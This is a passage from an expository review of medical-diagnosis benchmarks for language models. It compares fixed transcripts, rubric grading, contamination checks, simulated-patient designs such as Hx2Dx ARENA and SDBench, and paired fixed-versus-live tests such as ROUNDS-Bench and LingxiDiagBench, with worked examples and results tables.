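The overall score is the average of eleven figures, five of them from the twelve-way task. A lead of 0.012 is too small to mean much with 1,000 cases, since a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.016. Surprisingly, counting words does as well as a modern language model here, though not on the clinic transcripts.

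One explanation is that the generated text contains wording cues to the diagnosis. A single model wrote all the doctor's questions, and a single prompt shaped all the simulated patients, who were given their diagnoses. If the simulated patients with anxiety keep using the same few phrases, a word counter will pick up those phrases. Real patients vary their wording more, so the method would do worse in a clinic.

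But the word counter also had an advantage unrelated to generated text. It was trained on labelled cases from the same distribution as the test cases, while the language models got only instructions. From such training, a classifier can learn how common each diagnosis is and which of two similar codes the records tend to use. The results by task fit this explanation well. All 13 language models beat the word counters at telling depression from anxiety, but the word counter took the lead on the twelve-way task, where there are many more such patterns to learn. Even on the clinic transcripts, its average F1 on that task nearly matched the best language model's.

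A smaller training set could also account for some of the drop at the clinic. Xu and colleagues had 14,000 synthetic cases left after setting aside 2,000 for validation and testing, while the clinic set has only 1,709 cases in total.

Wording cues can't fully explain the change in ranking, because most of the open models scored higher on the clinic transcripts than on the synthetic ones. Qwen3-32B gained 0.042 in overall score, as much as logistic regression lost. Four other open models also improved, and only GPT-OSS-20B, whose output was suspicious, got worse. The real consultations may contain more of the evidence behind their labels than the generated ones do.

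Further runs could distinguish between these explanations. If the word counter relies on wording cues peculiar to the generator, it should do badly on clinic transcripts after training on synthetic ones. If its lead comes mainly from the number of training examples, training it on only 1,700 synthetic cases should remove that lead. If the lead comes from learning the coding habits, language models should catch up once they get labelled examples too.

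A word counter takes little computing power to run, so every fixed-transcript test should report its score. Ideally, the test's builders would train it separately on the full transcripts, the doctor's turns and the patient's turns, and also report what a program would score by always giving the most common diagnosis. In LingxiDiagBench, always answering "depressive episode" would be right for about 35% of the synthetic cases. If a language model does no better than these baselines, its score is not evidence that it understood the consultation. If the word counter scores well, the builders should check which words it relies on, although a high score doesn't prove that the transcripts are flawed.

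### Predicting the next question

LingxiDiagBench is also meant to test questioning with fixed transcripts, by comparing the model's proposed next question with the recorded one. The main measure is BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. It also uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings.

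Suppose the psychiatrist in the transcript next asked the teacher, "How is your appetite?" If a model proposes "How is your sleep?", its question matches three of the four words, even if the teacher has already described her sleep. The question "Have you ever felt unusually well and hardly needed rest?" matches none of them, although the answer could change the diagnosis. Comparing meanings instead of words wouldn't help much, because the better question also differs in meaning from the recorded one.

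The results suggest that the measure barely distinguishes between models. On the synthetic transcripts, all 13 models had BLEU scores between 19.7% and 22.7%. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, scored 21.9%, and Qwen3-32B scored 21.7%. Qwen3-32B had generated the doctor's side of these dialogues, with more detailed instructions, yet its questions matched the recorded ones no more closely than other models' questions did. At most points in an interview, a doctor could reasonably ask many different questions, and the transcript records only one of them.

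BLEU was higher on the clinic transcripts (29–34%) than on the synthetic ones, while ROUGE-L was lower, so which transcripts seem harder to predict depends on the measure. Next-question scores shouldn't count as evidence that a model asks good questions.

### Scoring one reply with a rubric

A rubric can give a model credit for a good question that nobody asked in the original conversation. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Language models generated most of them, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria for each one, according to *Medmarks* (2026). The tested model writes one reply to a fixed conversation, and a grader, usually another language model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. OpenAI was still using HealthBench to track its models in June 2026, according to its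 *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

In the teacher's case, psychiatrists could write a criterion such as "asks about past periods of elated mood or reduced need for sleep". Any wording of the question would earn the points. The conversation still ends with the model's question, so the test can't show whether the model would use her answer.

Rubrics depend on the judgement of those who write and apply them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgements from HealthBench and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about seeking context, which matter most for testing how well a model asks questions. Model graders can also be stricter than people. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians scored replies to real Chinese online consultations about seven points higher on average than model graders did.

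A rubric also misses errors that its writers didn't expect. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into each of a set of model replies. They measured how often the original scored higher than the damaged version, counting ties as half, so 1 is a perfect result and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench scored 0.599, and the newer HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question instead of eleven, was close to chance.

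Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, while physicians scored 43.7. The model's replies met more of the criteria, but a rubric whose scores change so little when errors are inserted can't establish that the replies were safer.

### Keeping cases hidden

A model's training data may include a public test, which researchers call *contamination*. The model can then give the right answer from memory. Fixed transcripts are especially vulnerable because the text is the same every time.

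Memorisation is hard to measure without access to the training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer choices from public examination questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. But their accuracy did not drop much on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation doesn't explain most of their score.

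Results were similar for published case reports. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of each report and asked for the second sentence. A manual check of the closest attempts found no exact matches. This is stronger evidence against word-for-word recall than against the models already knowing the diagnosis. *EarlyDx* (2026), which tested models on hospital radiology reports, concludes that no test of this kind can rule out that exposure to a text changed a model's answers, even if the model does not repeat the text.

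Using recent cases is a stronger safeguard. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models' scores on all its cases with their scores on cases published after their training ended. On the later cases, 32 models scored lower, by at most 3.99%. Some of that drop may reflect changes in medical knowledge since training. Publication dates also need checking. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) selected dermatology reports from 2025 onwards, then looked up when each text had first become public. Of 1,372 reports, 96 had appeared before the cutoff, some as preprints.

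A hidden set of cases lets a builder check directly for contamination. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) divided a benchmark of specialist consultations into public and private cases. They gave two models the public cases to memorise, and both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models being evaluated showed this pattern.

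The LingxiDiagBench leaderboard publishes its synthetic validation cases but keeps the clinic data and a hidden test split on its own servers, which also protects the patients. The protection is weaker when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because testers then have to send the transcripts to the developer. For the clinic results, Xu and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, which a hospital can run on its own machines.

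## Building a live test with a simulated patient

In a live test, each new piece of evidence depends on what the doctor agent does, so the builder can't script the whole consultation in advance. Instead, the builder has to supply something that can answer any question or test request, and rules for how it answers. Hx2Dx ARENA, the benchmark by Ravenda and colleagues, is a good starting design because it keeps the parts of the test separate.

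### One run, from referral to grade

Ravenda and colleagues used 1,000 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between September 1992 and June 2026. They left out patients who couldn't speak for themselves on arrival, such as people in a coma, because a relative would have had to answer the questions. A preparation step then splits each report into three parts:

- The *script* goes to the simulated patient. A language model writes it from the report, covering symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history.
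- The *registry* lists every examination finding and test result in the report. A chest X-ray stays an image and a blood panel stays a table.
- The reference diagnosis goes to the grader.

The doctor agent starts with the one-sentence referral $x_0$ and takes one action per turn. If it asks a question $q$, the simulated patient answers from the script $S$. If it requests an examination or test $r$, a separate *data agent* looks for it in the registry $R$. The reply at turn $t$ is therefore

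$$o_t = \begin{cases} \text{an answer drawn from } \hat{P}(\cdot \mid q, S) & \text{if the agent asks } q,\\ R[r] & \text{if it requests } r \text{ and } r \text{ is in } R,\\ \text{"unavailable"} & \text{if it requests } r \text{ and } r \text{ is not in } R, \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{P}$ again describes how the simulated patient replies. The agent chooses each action from the whole conversation so far, until it commits to a diagnosis or reaches the 50-turn limit.

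For the invented teacher, $x_0$ might be "A 34-year-old woman reports two months of low mood." A question about sleep goes to the simulated patient. An underactive thyroid can also cause low mood, so the model might request a thyroid blood test, and that request goes to the data agent. If her doctors never ordered the test, the data agent replies "unavailable".

In Ravenda and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, runs the registry and grades the diagnoses. It is also one of the seven doctor agents they compare, so in a seventh of the runs the agent questions a copy of itself and another copy grades the result. A builder can avoid this by giving the supporting roles to a model that isn't under test.

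*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026), an older benchmark, divides the work in much the same way among four agents. The doctor agent gets an objective, the patient agent gets the history and symptoms, the measurement agent gets the examination and test findings, and the moderator gets the correct diagnosis. The cases come from medical examination questions, hospital records and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4 sorted each case into a file with a section for each agent, and the researchers checked the files by hand.

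### How much the patient volunteers

Ravenda and colleagues' disclosure rule keeps the simulated patient from talking too freely, but a very terse patient also distorts the test. Doctors often begin with an open question such as "Tell me what's been happening", and a real patient may then talk for a minute or more. If the simulated patient replies only "I feel low", the agent has used a turn and learned very little. An agent that works through a checklist of narrow questions will do better, so the test penalises the good habit of asking open questions.

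Nori and colleagues go further in their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), where a single *gatekeeper* model answers both questions and test requests and refuses any that are too vague or broad. Refusing vague requests suits test orders, where a doctor has to name a particular scan, but it is less realistic for a conversation.

A better rule lets an open question bring out what the patient would naturally mention and keeps the rest for more specific questions. The builder can write this down fact by fact. For the teacher, it might look like this:

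| Fact | When the simulated patient gives it |
|---|---|
| Low mood, poor sleep, loss of interest in work | In reply to any opening question |
| Two earlier low spells | When the agent asks about her past mental health |
| Ten days of elated mood with little sleep | When the agent asks about unusually high mood, high energy or needing little sleep |
| The word "hypomania", or the diagnosis | Never |

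The third row takes the most judgement. Two psychiatrists might disagree about whether "Have your moods ever gone up and down?" should lead the patient to mention the ten days, and the choice changes how hard the case is. If the builder leaves it open, the reply will depend on the language model playing the patient and may differ from run to run.

The choice of patient model may also affect the results. When Schmidgall and colleagues used GPT-4 as the doctor and varied the patient model, accuracy was 52% with GPT-4, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. They suggest that GPT-4 gives more detailed answers. Each score has a margin of about three points, so the differences could be partly chance, but a builder should still use the same patient model throughout and report its exact version.

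### Tests that the record doesn't contain

A doctor agent will eventually request a test that the real doctors never ordered. Ravenda and colleagues answer "unavailable", which ensures that every result the agent sees comes from a real patient. But that answer also reveals that the real doctors didn't order the test.

Suppose two illnesses are equally likely so far, and doctors order a certain scan for 90% of patients with the first illness but only 20% of those with the second. The agent requests the scan and gets "unavailable". By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second illness is now

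$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89.$$

The agent has gone from 50% to 89% without a medical finding. Even an agent that doesn't do this calculation benefits if it drops a line of enquiry whenever a test is unavailable, because the replies steer it towards the path the real doctors took. The replies also discourage an agent with a sensible plan of its own, as Nori and colleagues noticed in their pilot studies. And a published report may omit a normal result, in which case "unavailable" wrongly implies that the doctors didn't do the test.

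The gatekeeper in Nori and colleagues' test closes this leak by inventing results without marking them as invented. The physicians who reviewed a sample of its replies agreed that none leaked the diagnosis. That is reassuring about individual replies, but the invented results may still be too typical of the disease, a problem that would show only across many cases.

Suppose a test is positive in 70% of real patients with illness A and 10% of those with illness B, and the two illnesses are equally common. An agent that follows the test will be right 80% of the time. If the gatekeeper is given the diagnosis and writes textbook results, the test might come back positive in 95% of the A cases and 2% of the B cases. The same agent would then be right 96.5% of the time, even though it reasons no better.

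Qiu and colleagues tried to make invented results more realistic by training a model on hospital records. It generates each result from the patient's background, including the final diagnosis, and all the results so far. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model produced a consistent series of results in 96.9% of 863 cases, compared with 88.8% for DeepSeek-v3, a general model that worked from instructions alone. Its numerical results varied a little less than real ones, with a normalised variance of 4.65 against 5.31. Any builder who invents results should make this comparison, because a narrow spread is a sign that the simulated patients are too typical.

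Gaps in the history need a different approach, since a patient who replies "unavailable" to a question about smoking would sound unrealistic. *AutoMedic* fills in missing history with plausible random details, but it never invents test results, because many of its cases test whether the agent can tell which tests are necessary. The random details must not change the correct answer, which keeps the reference diagnosis valid but also means that a good question about something the original case left out can never produce a useful clue.

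Neither rule for missing tests is clearly better. Replying "unavailable" suits an evaluation of reasoning from real evidence, while inventing a result suits an evaluation of how the agent plans a workup. A builder can find out how much the choice matters by counting requests for tests that aren't in the record and running a sample of cases under both rules. If the builder invents results, saving each one with its case ensures that the next agent to request that test gets the same result.

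### Which parts of the test get the diagnosis

The grader needs the reference diagnosis. Whether anything else should have it depends largely on the rule for missing tests.

In Hx2Dx ARENA and AgentClinic, the agents that answer the doctor agent don't have the diagnosis, so they can't reveal it or hint at it. Asking "What did the other doctor say you have?" won't help unless the script contains an answer. Hints could still enter during preparation, because the model that writes Ravenda and colleagues' scripts reads the case report and may give extra space to symptoms that turned out to matter. But a clinician can read a script before any run starts, which is much easier than checking thousands of conversations for hints.

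Without the diagnosis, a model that has to invent test results might return a normal biopsy for a patient with cancer. Nori and colleagues therefore give the gatekeeper the full case file, including the diagnosis, but forbid it to interpret results or offer an impression of the case. It reveals a *pathognomonic* finding, one that settles the diagnosis by itself, only if the agent requests the exact test that shows it.

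Including the diagnosis in the patient's profile, as LingxiDiagBench does, is hardest to justify when the simulated patient only talks, because a patient can describe poor sleep without knowing the diagnosis. If the script already covers the symptoms, leaving out the diagnosis doesn't make the simulation worse.

A builder could combine the two approaches by withholding the diagnosis from the simulated patient and giving it only to a separate agent that invents missing test results. That agent would have fewer chances to hint at the diagnosis because it would never hold a conversation.

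### Turn limits and test prices

Without a turn limit, an agent could ask about every symptom and order every test. Ravenda and colleagues set their 50-turn limit partly to prevent that. *AutoMedic* and AgentClinic allow 20 turns.

The turn limit can change the score more than the choice of model. In AgentClinic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25% when Schmidgall and colleagues cut the limit from 20 interactions to 10. Raising it to 30 also lowered accuracy slightly, possibly because the longer conversation was harder to process. Even 50 turns can be restrictive, since two of the models Ravenda and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B, used nearly all of them. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy at several limits. Each limit should be tested in a separate run, because an agent with 10 turns ought to plan its questions differently from one with 50.

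A turn limit is also easy to get around if the agent can ask ten questions at once. *AutoMedic* discourages this with an efficiency score. A conversation that ends in a wrong answer scores 0, and one that ends in a correct answer scores

$$\frac{1}{\text{average number of words per turn}}.$$

An agent that averages 20 words a turn scores 0.05 for a correct answer, and one that averages 60 scores about 0.017. The formula penalizes kind words and careful explanations as much as lists of questions. Limiting the agent to one question per turn would be a more direct solution.

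Turns also count a question about appetite the same as a biopsy. Nori and colleagues use prices instead:

$$\text{cost of a case} = \$300 \times \text{visits} + \text{price of every test ordered}.$$

Consecutive questions count as one visit, and ordering a test ends the visit. If an agent asks the teacher twelve questions, orders a thyroid test, asks three more questions and gives its diagnosis, the case costs $600 for the two visits plus the price of the test. A language model translates each order into a standard American billing code, which is priced from a large US health system's 2023 list. This makes questions cheap and scans expensive, which is roughly right. But as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, the prices don't account for pain, risk or a three-week wait for an appointment.

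### Exact or partial credit

The grader needs a rule for nearly correct answers. In their main results, Ravenda and colleagues count a partially correct diagnosis as a success if it names the right category or mechanism of disease but is less specific than the reference diagnosis. Their reference diagnoses can be as narrow as a tumour subtype or a genetic variant, which doctors often learn only from a late test. They argue that a partially correct answer would still send the patient to the right specialist.

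SDBench is stricter. Its grader scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only 4 and 5 count as correct. An answer gets 4 if it misses a detail but treatment would stay largely the same. It gets 3 if it names the right general category but makes an error that would change the workup or the outlook. For the teacher, "a mood disorder" would probably count as correct in Hx2Dx ARENA and wrong in SDBench, so accuracy figures from the two benchmarks aren't comparable even when the cases come from the same journal.

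The scoring rule affects weak models most. With partial credit, GLM 5.3 Flash, the best model in Ravenda and colleagues' live test, scores 54.4%, about twice Gemma 3 27B's 25.7%. If only exact answers count, GLM scores 36.6%, almost six times Gemma's 6.2%. Gemma also drops from first to last among the three weakest models, although it is only one case behind the next model.

Publishing all the grades lets readers apply either rule. The automatic grader should also be checked against human graders. Nori and colleagues had physicians grade 112 diagnoses, half from their best system and half from human doctors. The physicians disagreed with the automatic grader on five and thought it was too strict on four of those. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'.

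### Testing a model with tools, or against physicians

A live test can also evaluate a model together with its tools. AgentClinic lets the doctor agent browse the web, consult textbooks, review its own reasoning or keep a notebook from one patient to the next. The notebook improved Llama 3's accuracy by up to a relative 92%, but some models did worse with some tools. The order of the cases may affect the score when the agent keeps a notebook, because it can use what it wrote about earlier patients. Builders who allow a notebook should shuffle the cases and repeat the run.

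Nori and colleagues describe a more elaborate system of this kind, Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's output for errors. The panel then agrees on whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis.

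In one SDBench case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test, and made the correct diagnosis for $795. Over all 304 cases, the panel, run without a budget, cut o3's average cost by about 40%, to $4,735. It also raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, to 81.9%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant.

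SDBench gives human doctors the same gatekeeper and opening summary as the models, through a text chat. In the 2025 version of the study, 21 generalists from the US and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried cases from the most recent 56. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the headline result was that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate. But the researchers had barred the doctors from using search engines or other references, partly because the published cases are online.

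The version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 includes a fairer comparison. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. The system's score was therefore "more than twice" the physicians', according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

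That is still a large lead on cases that both sides had to work up themselves. But the system was compared with individual physicians, and EconoTimes notes that the study included no specialist teams. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients. The complex cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, so neither the system nor the physicians had to get a clear history from a confused or frightened person. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will use the system.

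Other researchers can run *SDBench*. Nori, Daswani and colleagues offer the journal cases under licence, a set drawn from hospital records to researchers with the right credentials, and five synthetic cases to anyone.

### Stored answers to free questions

Some designs fall between a fixed transcript and a free conversation. The agent can ask for anything in its own words, but the reply comes from a set that the builder prepared beforehand. Hx2Dx ARENA's registry already works this way for tests, as does the clinical staff agent in *AutoMedic*. A builder can do the same for the patient's history by storing each fact as a separate entry with a fixed reply. A matching program then finds the entry that fits the question.

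If one agent asks the teacher "Have you ever felt on top of the world?" and another asks "Any periods of unusually high energy?", both get the same stored sentence about the ten days, so neither gets a more generous answer. A psychiatrist can read every possible reply before the test begins, which is impossible when a model writes new ones each time. The remaining variation comes from how the program matches questions to stored entries. To measure it, the builder can collect a few hundred questions from trial runs, have people mark the right entry for each, and count how often the program picks a different one.

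The drawback is that the exchange is no longer much of a conversation, because a stored patient can't misunderstand a question, ask what a word means or become more open with an agent that listens well. If the agent follows up with "What did you mean by brilliant?", there may be no entry to return. The builder therefore can't score communication at all. Each entry should also hold just one fact, because if a single reply covers the elated mood, the short nights and the two books, one lucky question reveals the whole episode.

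SDBench's gatekeeper also makes the exchange less like a conversation, because its replies read like entries in a medical record. Nori and colleagues describe it as an oracle about the patient and concentrate on accuracy and cost. A language model still writes the replies, so the design doesn't make them as repeatable as stored ones.

A builder who wants natural speech and fixed content could have the matching program choose the fact and a language model put it into the patient's words. The model might still drop or add a detail, so the system would have to check each reply against the stored fact before the doctor agent sees it.

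## Running the same cases in both formats

To find out how much accuracy a model loses by having to collect the evidence itself, a tester can give it the same cases twice, once as full cases and once as live consultations. In this *paired design*, the model, the cases, the reference diagnoses and the grader stay the same, and only the format changes. The drop in accuracy is the *gathering loss*:

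$$\text{gathering loss} = \text{full-case accuracy} - \text{live accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{full}} - n_{\text{live}}}{N},$$

where $n_{\text{full}}$ is the number of cases the model gets right only from the full case, $n_{\text{live}}$ the number it gets right only in the live test, and $N$ the total. Cases with the same result in both formats cancel out. If each format had its own cases, one set might simply be harder.

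Suppose a model diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly when given the full case, but only 45 in live consultations. Switching to the live format may have made 15 correct diagnoses wrong and no wrong ones right, or made 30 correct diagnoses wrong and 15 wrong ones right. The second pattern would mean that many answers change for reasons other than missing evidence, so it helps to publish the number of changes in each direction.

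The two formats often differ in more than who gathers the evidence, although the term "gathering loss" implies that this is the only difference.

### ROUNDS-Bench

Zhan and colleagues used the paired design in ROUNDS-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026. It has 468 cases, 78 from each of six fields, including cardiology and neurology. Just under half come from medical examinations, and the rest from case reports and hospital data. A language model divided each case into six sections: patient information, main complaint, history of the present illness, past medical history, physical examination and test results.

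In the full-case test, the model reads all six sections. In the live test, it starts with the first two and makes one request per turn, for up to ten turns. It can ask for either history section, the physical examination or one named test. The simulated patient returns the matching passage word for word, so the evidence is worded the same in both formats.

This keeps the comparison clean but makes the questioning very simple, because one request for the past medical history returns the whole section. If the invented teacher were one of the cases, the agent could learn about her ten elated days without asking about elated mood. An agent can still go wrong by skipping a section, choosing the wrong tests or stopping too early.

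All 15 models did worse in live simulated consultations than with fixed transcripts. Exact accuracy, which counts a diagnosis as correct only if the subtype is also right, fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points.

| Model | Full case | Live | Drop in points | Live evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% | 49.4% | 15.8 | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.4% | 48.3% | 11.1 | 51.3% |
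| DeepSeek-v3 | 59.2% | 46.2% | 13.0 | 50.2% |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 53.4% | 44.9% | 8.6 | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 39.5% | 13.9 | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.4% | 33.9% | 19.5 | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.0% | 23.3% | 23.7 | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.5% | 36.5% | 9.0 | 44.0% |

Three of these models scored 53.4% on the full cases, but their live scores ranged from 33.9% to 44.9%. The full-case results alone would give no reason to prefer any of the three. Newer models have since overtaken all 15, so the drops may differ in size for current models.

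The two "distilled" models in the table, trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, lost the most accuracy. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to reason from complete information but not to decide what to ask. Trouble with the output format could also contribute, because the live test requires a set form of words at every turn. That seems especially likely for the smallest distilled model, which got only 0.9% of the cases right live, about four out of 468. The published drop for that model is 8.1 points, but its two accuracies differ by 13.2. Using 13.2 would raise the average drop only to about 13.1.

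### The evidence score

ROUNDS-Bench also requires the model to give three findings that support its diagnosis. DeepSeek-v3, which is also one of the 15 models, grades these findings. It gives 2 points if all three are genuine and clearly support the diagnosis, 1 if only one or two are valid or the link to the diagnosis is weak, and 0 if none are valid. In the live test, a finding counts as genuine only if the agent obtained it during the consultation. The evidence score is the percentage of cases that earn 2 points.

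Suppose an agent never learns about the teacher's elated days but guesses "bipolar disorder" because her low spells began early and came back. Its diagnosis is correct, but its evidence would probably earn 1 point at most.

The evidence score fell by 24.36 points on average, nearly twice as much as accuracy did. Part of that fall comes from the scoring rule, because a model with the full case can cite anything in it, while an agent that made four requests has much less to cite.

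Gemini's live accuracy was about 7 points higher than its evidence score, so at least about 7% of its cases were correct diagnoses without full support. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the share is about 7%, but it could be higher because a wrong diagnosis can also earn 2 points for evidence. If that happened in 10% of cases, about 17% would be correct diagnoses without full support. Their combined measure, the share of cases with both a correct diagnosis and full support, avoids this problem.

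The paper says DeepSeek-v3 has the best evidence score, but gives that score as 54.3% in the text and 50.2% in the results table. If the table is right, Qwen3-14B scored higher, at 52.1%.

### How much evidence the agent could reach

Some of the accuracy drop in ROUNDS-Bench would occur even if the agent chose its requests perfectly. Zhan and colleagues print in full the case of a 44-year-old man with chills and joint pain. His record contains about 15 test results, including four kinds of imaging, an electrocardiogram and a heart biopsy. An agent that spends three turns on his history and examination can request at most seven tests, while a model given the full case sees all the results.

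The instructions also differ. The full-case instruction is to give the most accurate diagnosis, while the live instruction is to gather "only the necessary clinical information" and order tests only when needed. Zhan and colleagues link the drop to agents settling on a diagnosis too early, but an agent that stops early is partly following its instructions. Rerunning the live test with 30 turns and no mention of efficiency would show how much this contributes to the drop.

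The results by field are also hard to interpret. Accuracy fell most in neurology and in metabolic and kidney disease. Zhan and colleagues point out that neurological diagnosis needs a detailed physical examination, and that kidney and metabolic diagnosis needs combinations of laboratory values. But when each test takes a turn, a diagnosis that depends on five blood values is also the hardest to reach within the turn limit.

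### The same quiz cases with and without answer choices

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) publishes short multiple-choice cases called Clinical Challenges. *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* compares 815 of these cases in their original form with live versions, in which one agent plays the patient and another supplies examination findings, laboratory results and images. A separate instance of GPT-4o grades the free-text answers.

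| Model | Full case, with choices | Live, with choices | Live, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9% | 49.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |

The first two columns use different formats but the same answer choices. Scores fell by between 10.7 and 35.0 points from the first column to the second. The distilled model again lost the most, although it scored almost as well as Llama 3 on the full cases.

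The score for o1 falls 48 points from the first column to the last, but only 10.7 of those points come from changing the format while keeping the answer choices. The other 37.4 come from removing the choices, so comparing only those two columns would overstate the effect of the format. The choices may also help with the interview if the agent sees them beforehand, because they show which illnesses it has to tell apart.

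Models were also less accurate in conversation in the CRAFT-MD tests by Johri, Schlessinger and colleagues (2025), in Ravenda and colleagues' Hx2Dx ARENA, and in VivaBench, a set of 1,762 cases described in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

### Reading the gap in LingxiDiagBench

LingxiDiagBench shows that a comparison between formats can mislead when other things change too. On the twelve-way task, Grok 4.1 Fast was 35.1% accurate with the synthetic transcripts but 25.5% accurate when it interviewed simulated patients without a set procedure. On the two-way task of telling depression from anxiety, its accuracy instead rose from 84.1% with transcripts to 88.6% with interviews. Xu and colleagues attribute lower live scores to ineffective information gathering, which would not explain the rise. Their published figures suggest other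 explanations for both changes.

*The live test probably used only 200 cases.* Xu and colleagues report 1,000 cases for the transcript test but give no number for the live test. All the live accuracies on the four-way and twelve-way tasks are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 cases. Grok's 88.6% on the two-way task fits 39 correct answers out of 44. At its transcript accuracy it would have got 37 right, so the apparent improvement is two patients. Some other two-way results fit 52 cases instead of 44, which suggests that even the live runs didn't all use the same two-way cases.

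*The live cases probably had a different mix of diagnoses.* When only the first-listed diagnosis counts, all 13 language models beat the 35% that a program would score on the transcripts by always answering "depressive episode". In the live test, 51 of the 52 combinations of model and interviewing strategy scored below 35%. Either almost every model became worse than a program that always gives the same answer, or depression was less common among the live cases.

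Grok's F1 scores support the second explanation. On the transcripts, its average F1 was 0.195 when every diagnosis counted equally and 0.409 when common diagnoses counted for more, because it did better on the common ones. In the live test, both averages were 0.211, as expected if the diagnoses were about equally common. A more even mix makes it harder to choose among the twelve diagnoses, even for a model that interviews perfectly, so the drop from 35.1% to 25.5% is poor evidence about the quality of Grok's questions.

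The scoring rule changes between tables. On the transcripts, twelve-way accuracy seems to count the whole list of codes, but in Xu and colleagues' live interviews with simulated patients built from clinic records, it equals the share of correct first diagnoses in every row. When only the first diagnosis counts in both formats, Qwen3-8B's accuracy falls from 51.2% on the clinic transcripts to 43.0% live, whereas its twelve-way accuracy rises from 4.1% to 43.0%.

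A later result from Xu and colleagues also suggests that the 4.1% reflects how the model lists codes. Training Qwen3-8B on synthetic cases raised its accuracy on the clinic transcripts to 41.4%. Its first diagnosis was already right about half the time before that, so the training probably changed mainly how many codes it gave.

*One model's answers were probably unreadable.* GPT-OSS-20B's results on the clinic transcripts are also suspicious in the twelve-way task, where it scored 5.0%. On the synthetic transcripts, 46.3% of its first diagnoses were correct. Xu and colleagues don't explain the result, but its average F1 of 0.009 again points to a fault in the output or the scoring.

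The patients built from clinic records allow a better comparison, as long as only the four-way task and the first diagnosis are used. The live figures below come from interviews without a set procedure.

| Model | Four-way, transcripts | Four-way, live | First diagnosis correct, transcripts | First diagnosis correct, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.8% | 36.5% | 50.6% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.8% | 36.5% | 52.2% | 40.5% |
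| Qwen3-8B | 45.6% | 40.0% | 51.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.4% | 42.5% | 47.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 49.4% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.4% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 43.0% |

Every model except GPT-OSS-20B lost between 5.6 and 9.9 points on the four-way task. The results for the first diagnosis are less consistent, and Baichuan-M2-32B shows no loss. The four-way drop may have occurred because the psychiatrists in the transcripts asked better questions than the models did, or because their questions hinted at the diagnosis.

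### The best interviewing strategy depended on the patients

Xu and colleagues compared free-form interviews with three structured strategies. The first follows a decision tree of symptoms, and the second follows the five-phase outline used to generate the transcripts. The third uses the same outline but also lets the agent retrieve the diagnostic guidelines for the three most likely illnesses.

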